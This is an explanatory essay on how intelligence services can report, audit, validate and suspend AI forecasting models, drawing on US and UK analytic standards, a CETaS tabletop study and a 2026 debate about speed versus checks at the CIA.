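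The experiments give some reassurance that learning about a model's weaknesses need not put people off using it. Cabrera and colleagues found that people relied more on the AI where there was no warning, and that the notes did not significantly change their ratings of trust. On traffic lights, people given Mozannar and colleagues' lessons chose the AI's answer in 25.5% of cases, compared with 16.5% without lessons. But those AIs were right most of the time, while about five out of six alerts in the earlier attack example were false. A course that covered only failures could make new analysts too distrustful of the model, so instructors should include ordinary cases in which its forecasts were sound.

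Course material that lists where the model underestimates the risk of attack could help a militia choose where to strike, so it should be protected at least as closely as the model's forecasts.

Analysts who always work with the model may lose the ability to judge without it, or never acquire it. The chess experiment tested only the moves that followed the AI's help, so it can't show whether this happens over months. The service could withhold the forecast in one case out of ten until the analyst has recorded her final estimate, with exceptions for urgent alerts. If she handles 20 cases a week, this would give about 100 unaided judgements a year. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* notes that measuring one person's calibration often takes 100 or more. These judgements would also help instructors choose future lessons, because they show where analysts do better than the model and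 where both need more evidence.

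## Reporting model-based findings and keeping the checks in place

A trained analyst may know where the model's forecasts are too low, but the minister or commander who reads her assessment probably doesn't. The reader hasn't seen the alert or the intercept and may have five minutes to read the page, so the assessment has to state clearly how likely an attack is and how much that judgement depends on the model. Her colleagues also need a record so they can check later whether she was right.

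### Putting a probability into words

American and British agencies use fixed terms for ranges of probability. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive for all US intelligence agencies, has seven ranges, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) to "almost certain" (95–99%). The director of national intelligence approved the standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets standards for more than 1,700 government analysts. Its *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out a Probability Yardstick, also with seven ranges.

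The table applies both scales to the invented figures for the northern district.

| Probability of an attack | Where it comes from | US term | UK term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Base rate | Almost no chance | Remote chance |
| 8% | Alert, but operators heard nothing | Very unlikely | Between two ranges; nearest is "highly unlikely" |
| 20% | The model's forecast | On the border of "very unlikely" and "unlikely" | Highly unlikely |
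| 38% | Alert and intercept, if such orders are common in quiet weeks | Unlikely | Between two ranges; nearest is "realistic possibility" |
| 67% | Alert and intercept, if such orders are rare in quiet weeks | Likely | Likely |

The forecast that set off the alert translates to "highly unlikely" on the British scale. A busy reader could find that reassuring, even though the danger is ten times the usual level. The analyst can prevent this by adding the comparison with a normal week. She should also be careful when sharing assessments with allies, because 38% is "unlikely" on the American scale but closest to "a realistic possibility" on the British one.

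PHIA prefers words to numbers because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look too precise. This reason doesn't apply to the model's output, which is already a number and has a record that anyone with access can test. The analyst can therefore give the model's 20% as a number when she describes her sources, and use a standard term for her own judgement.

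### Probability and confidence

Analysts also rate their confidence in a judgement, which is different from the probability of the event. PHIA defines analytical confidence as the soundness and stability of the foundations on which the probability rests. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low based on the information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex and changeable the situation is.

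A forecast can give a probability near 0% or 100% and still warrant little confidence. If a new version of a model gives a 95% chance of attack but has only a month of past forecasts, the analyst should have low confidence in that figure. The analyst should have much more confidence in a 20% forecast from a version that has been well calibrated in similar districts for years.

Readers often confuse confidence levels with degrees of likelihood. In a 2019 paper that ODNI later released, the US National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) reports that senior readers complained about sentences that combined the two. Since 2015, ODNI has banned American analysts from putting both in the same sentence. NIU found that the confusion continued, partly because agencies used different criteria, and that most products seemed to default to "moderate".

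Likelihood and confidence are also not fully independent. NIU cites "almost certainly" followed by "low confidence" as a nonsensical pairing. If an analyst's probabilities are calibrated, her estimate today must equal the average of the estimates that new evidence could lead her to. If she starts at 97%, the chance that she will later drop to 50% or below is at most 0.03 / 0.50, or 6%. If she starts at 67%, it could be as high as 66%. So a "likely" judgement can rest on weak evidence, but an analyst who expects new evidence to overturn her judgement shouldn't write "almost certain".

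### What the assessment could look like

An assessment of the northern district might read:

> A deadly attack in the northern district is likely in the week to Sunday. Last week we judged it a remote chance. We have low confidence in this judgement because it depends on a forecasting model's alert and one intercepted order to move. With only one of them, we would judge an attack highly unlikely. We do not yet know how often this commander gives such orders in weeks without an attack. The model gave a 20% chance of attack, against a usual rate of 2%. About one in six of its alerts is followed by an attack. We found no link between the intercept and the press reports behind the alert. Cloud hid the militia's depot on Wednesday. A full depot would strengthen the judgement, and news of a military exercise would weaken it.

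The text follows several of ODNI's rules, which require analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, separate information from judgement, explain any change from earlier assessments, and name signs that would alter their view. The analyst includes the sentence about press reports to rule out double counting. If the district were remote, she would add that the model's forecasts for such places have been too low. She would leave out the model's weaknesses that don't affect this case.

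The alert and the intercept contribute equally to the judgement, since each multiplies the odds by ten. Starting from the base rate of 2%, either one alone raises the probability only to 17%, which would not justify "likely". It would therefore be inaccurate to write that the judgement rests "mainly on an intercept", though an analyst could easily do so because a secret recording sounds more impressive than a computer's forecast.

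An analyst can use the same calculation to decide whether to mention a model. She works out what she would have concluded without it, and if the standard term would change, she should tell the reader about the model. If software only translated a document or sorted reports by date, a note in the file is usually enough, although mistranslating the crucial sentence would matter as much as a bad forecast.

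PHIA's *Common Analytical Standards* (2025) requires a fully referenced copy of each assessment for audit. Analysts cite the main evidence for each judgement and any contradictory evidence that affects it. They also record their methods, but can choose whether to mention them in the published version.

### What senior officials wanted before they would act

The most detailed public study of how decision-makers react to model-based reporting was published in 2024 by Hughes and colleagues from the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS). Between June 2023 and January 2024, they held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. They then ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from across government discussed an imagined election security crisis. The officials received assessments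 based on made-up output from a plausible machine-learning classifier.

The officials examined this intelligence much more closely than is usual for other sources. All were uncomfortable with output from a model that nobody could interpret, and they wanted other evidence to support it. A minority asked for technical details, such as how developers had trained and tested the model and how it had performed before. Officials were generally more willing to believe that AI could detect an event than that it could establish the cause.

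They thought AI-enriched intelligence was useful for starting an investigation and deciding where to collect more information, but not enough on its own for high-stakes action.

Participants' knowledge of AI varied widely. Officials with technical expertise led the conversation and left others out of parts of it. One participant knew so little about AI that they didn't feel able to make a decision. The group considered it essential to have an expert present to answer questions.

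The exercise shows what officials said would make them trust a model, but not whether their trust was well placed, because the output was fictitious and had no record of accuracy. Hughes and colleagues describe no comparison group that received the same intelligence without the AI label, and they warn that people may behave differently when researchers are watching. They also left tactical decisions out of the study, so the findings apply better to ministers than to commanders making urgent decisions, such as whether to warn a garrison.

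### The CETaS proposals

Hughes and colleagues made six recommendations. PHIA should write guidance with standard terms for AI-related uncertainty and a threshold for telling readers that AI was involved. Assessments should have a main text that anyone can understand and an annex that technical readers can request. The UK Intelligence Assessment Academy should assess analysts' training needs, and decision-makers and their staff should receive basic briefings on AI. Officials should also be able to attend a short expert briefing on the model's limits before high-stakes meetings.

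The sixth proposal was a formal accreditation programme. A central body would set minimum requirements for robustness, security, transparency, and a record of the model's biases. Each organisation would then test whether a model suits a specific problem, and the programme would accredit the organisation's testing process. This division of work makes sense for forecasting models because a central team could check that a model is secure and well documented, but only people who know the northern district are likely to notice that press coverage there is poor.

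Accreditation has to apply to a particular version, because retraining can introduce new errors. If developers retrain monthly, a full review each time would be impractical. A service could instead compare the old and new versions on past cases and repeat the full review only when the results differ by more than an agreed amount.

The study also suggests condensing technical detail into one "statistical confidence" rating. Analysts would reduce details such as error rates and the origin of the training data to the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, then combine those two into the rating. This would help them choose the probability term and confidence statement. But a single rating for the whole model would hide the kinds of cases it handles poorly, so analysts need a rating for the kind of case they are assessing.

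It is unclear how much of this the government has adopted. PHIA published its explanation of uncertainty and its common standards on 24 March 2025, almost a year after the study, and neither mentions AI. Internal guidance may still exist, since PHIA lets organisations expand on the standards and much of their practice is secret. The American directive doesn't mention AI either, but its rule on describing "methodologies" plainly covers a forecasting model.

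### Records that let someone check the work

The audit copy should record the model's version, when it last took in data, the forecast, and the threshold at which it raised an alert, because the label "forecasting model" alone is of little use a year later. For a language model, the copy should also include the prompt and the documents the model retrieved. If developers later discover that one version counted clashes twice, the service can list every assessment that relied on that version and correct those that matter.

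Version records also help staff notice gradual decline in a model's performance. Hughes and colleagues cite research by Vela and colleagues, who found that machine-learning models got worse over time in 91% of cases as new data drifted from the training data.

Analysts can find new regions where the model is weak by logging overrides, the cases where an analyst changed the model's number. Suppose analysts raised 30 forecasts of 10% in one border province, and attacks followed in eight of those cases. If the model were calibrated for those cases, there would be less than a 1% chance of seeing at least eight attacks. But the analysts may have chosen those cases because they had intercepts, and the model could still be right on average across the province. Someone should check all the 10% forecasts for the province, including those that nobody changed, before adding the province to the record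 of weaknesses.

That record needs a named owner. Developers may be too quick to mark a fault as fixed, while analysts may keep complaining about a fault that disappeared two versions ago. The owner should therefore work for neither the development team nor the analysts who use the model most. The owner decides what evidence is enough to add or close an entry, and a deputy takes over when the owner changes jobs.

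The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle*, an opinion article, proposes a much fuller log. It argues that the hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases she weighed usually aren't passed on with the finished document, and that AI tools could record them in searchable form. This would help reviewers, but an AI-written log could contain tidier reasons than the analyst actually had. It would also bring many secret sources together in one place.

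Outcome reviews compare judgements with what happened, whereas in the reviews that ODNI already requires, each agency evaluates its products against the analytic standards. Evaluators can judge sourcing and argument on the day of publication, but a well-argued assessment can still be wrong. In *The ODNI Rating Scale Issues Abound*, van Gelder (2019) also questions whether the method used to rate products is reliable and valid, and notes that the document describing it did not appear to be public.

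An outcome review works only if the original judgement was clear enough to check. PHIA asks for a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. "An attack is likely in the week to Sunday" meets this standard, unlike "tensions could lead to violence", which has no timeframe. Reviewers can then group judgements by probability term and count how many came true, but they need a lot of judgements. If 40 "likely" judgements each had a 65% chance of being right, anything from 20 to 32 correct would be unsurprising, so a review of 40 would catch only large errors.

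### When to suspend a model

A service should decide in advance what would make it stop using a model's alerts, because people who depend on them will find reasons to keep using them. Some problems justify suspending the alerts immediately, such as a broken data feed, signs of tampering, or a new version that developers released without telling anyone.

A gradual decline calls for a numerical rule. In the earlier example, the model raises about 188 alerts every four weeks, and about 32 of them are correct. Suppose the service suspends the model whenever fewer than 20 are correct. A model that is working normally would fall below 20 by chance in about 0.5% of four-week periods, so the risk of a mistaken suspension over a year would be roughly 7%. The real risk would be higher because attacks cluster in time. If the model's precision fell by half, the rule would detect this within four weeks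 about four times out of five.

A ceasefire or successful patrols would also lower precision, so low precision doesn't always mean the model has failed. The owner of the record should look into these explanations during the suspension, using the random checks of places without alerts to see whether the model is also missing more attacks.

While a model is suspended, its alerts should not direct collection or appear in assessments, but it can keep running in the background so that analysts can use its forecasts to test any repair. In the meantime, they need another way to choose where to look, such as a list of districts with recent attacks. That list is also a fair standard for judging whether the repaired model is worth bringing back.

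### Speed and validation in 2026

These checks take time, and the CIA's leaders have argued for speed in 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*, reports that Ratcliffe plans to correct course as needed instead of waiting for a risk-free approach. Outside the agency, SCSP and ASPI's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) had already criticised managers who banned generative AI or limited it to narrow tasks such as summarising documents. Schlickenmaier, a former CIA senior analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, published in *Studies in Intelligence*, that without radical change the agencies could become obsolete before they notice.

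The strongest argument for speed is that caution can delay an assessment until after the attack, when it is worthless. ODNI lists timeliness among its five main standards. The Cipher Brief's *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, another opinion article, argues that the US standards date from a time when information was scarce, and that following them could become a bureaucratic performance.

Ratcliffe offered recent operations as evidence, including the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and what he called a "technology-enabled search" for an American airman shot down over Iran. FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* reports that he also cited nearly 400 technology purchases under a new, faster process. The operations suggest that technology can help the CIA find a person, but the agency chose to publicise these successes, and Ratcliffe gave no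 comparable list of failures. Finding an airman is a different task from estimating whether a militia will attack next week. The number of purchases indicates how fast the agency buys technology, but not whether its assessments have become more accurate.

Other writers in *Studies in Intelligence* worry that fluent AI-written assessments will get more weight than they deserve. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst in US naval intelligence, makes a related argument about digital platforms in general. He argues that systems that reward speed and easy reading gradually make it harder for analysts to withhold judgment when they don't know enough, and that this rarely causes an immediate error. These arguments are about how people think and don't measure analysts' work. The experiments on pilots, doctors and pathologists make the danger plausible, but they didn't test AI-written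 intelligence.

The two sides are closer than the speeches suggest. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* reports that Ellis expects humans to keep making the important decisions. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief credits him with asking how analysts should source and validate AI-assisted work and how much confidence it deserves. The article adds that an analyst may get a machine's result in seconds and then wait days for other agencies to coordinate and approve the product. In that case, leaders could save more time by speeding up approvals than by dropping checks on the model. An agency that promises to correct its course also needs records of its mistakes.

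How much delay a check justifies depends on the decision. In the earlier example, an evacuation causes 600 units of harm and prevents 1,000 if an attack is coming, so it is justified when the probability of attack is 67%. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the intercept only repeats the news. If it does, the probability falls back to 17%, and evacuating does 430 units more harm than it prevents, on average. A check that always detects the repetition therefore saves an average of 21.5 units. If each hour of delay lets 1% of the preventable harm occur, each hour adds about 6.4 units of expected harm, so the check is worthwhile if it takes less than about three hours.

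Agencies could settle some of the dispute with evidence from their own rollout. *Human centred ways of working with AI in intelligence analysis*, a UK government booklet, records that users wanted to know whether proving a tool's worth always requires costly and disruptive experiments. Such experiments may not always be necessary. If 20 teams are due to receive the same software over a year, managers can draw lots for the order and compare the speed and accuracy of the teams that have it with those of the teams still waiting. To look for Edmondson's slower harm, managers would have to keep testing how well analysts judge cases without the software, long after every team had received it.
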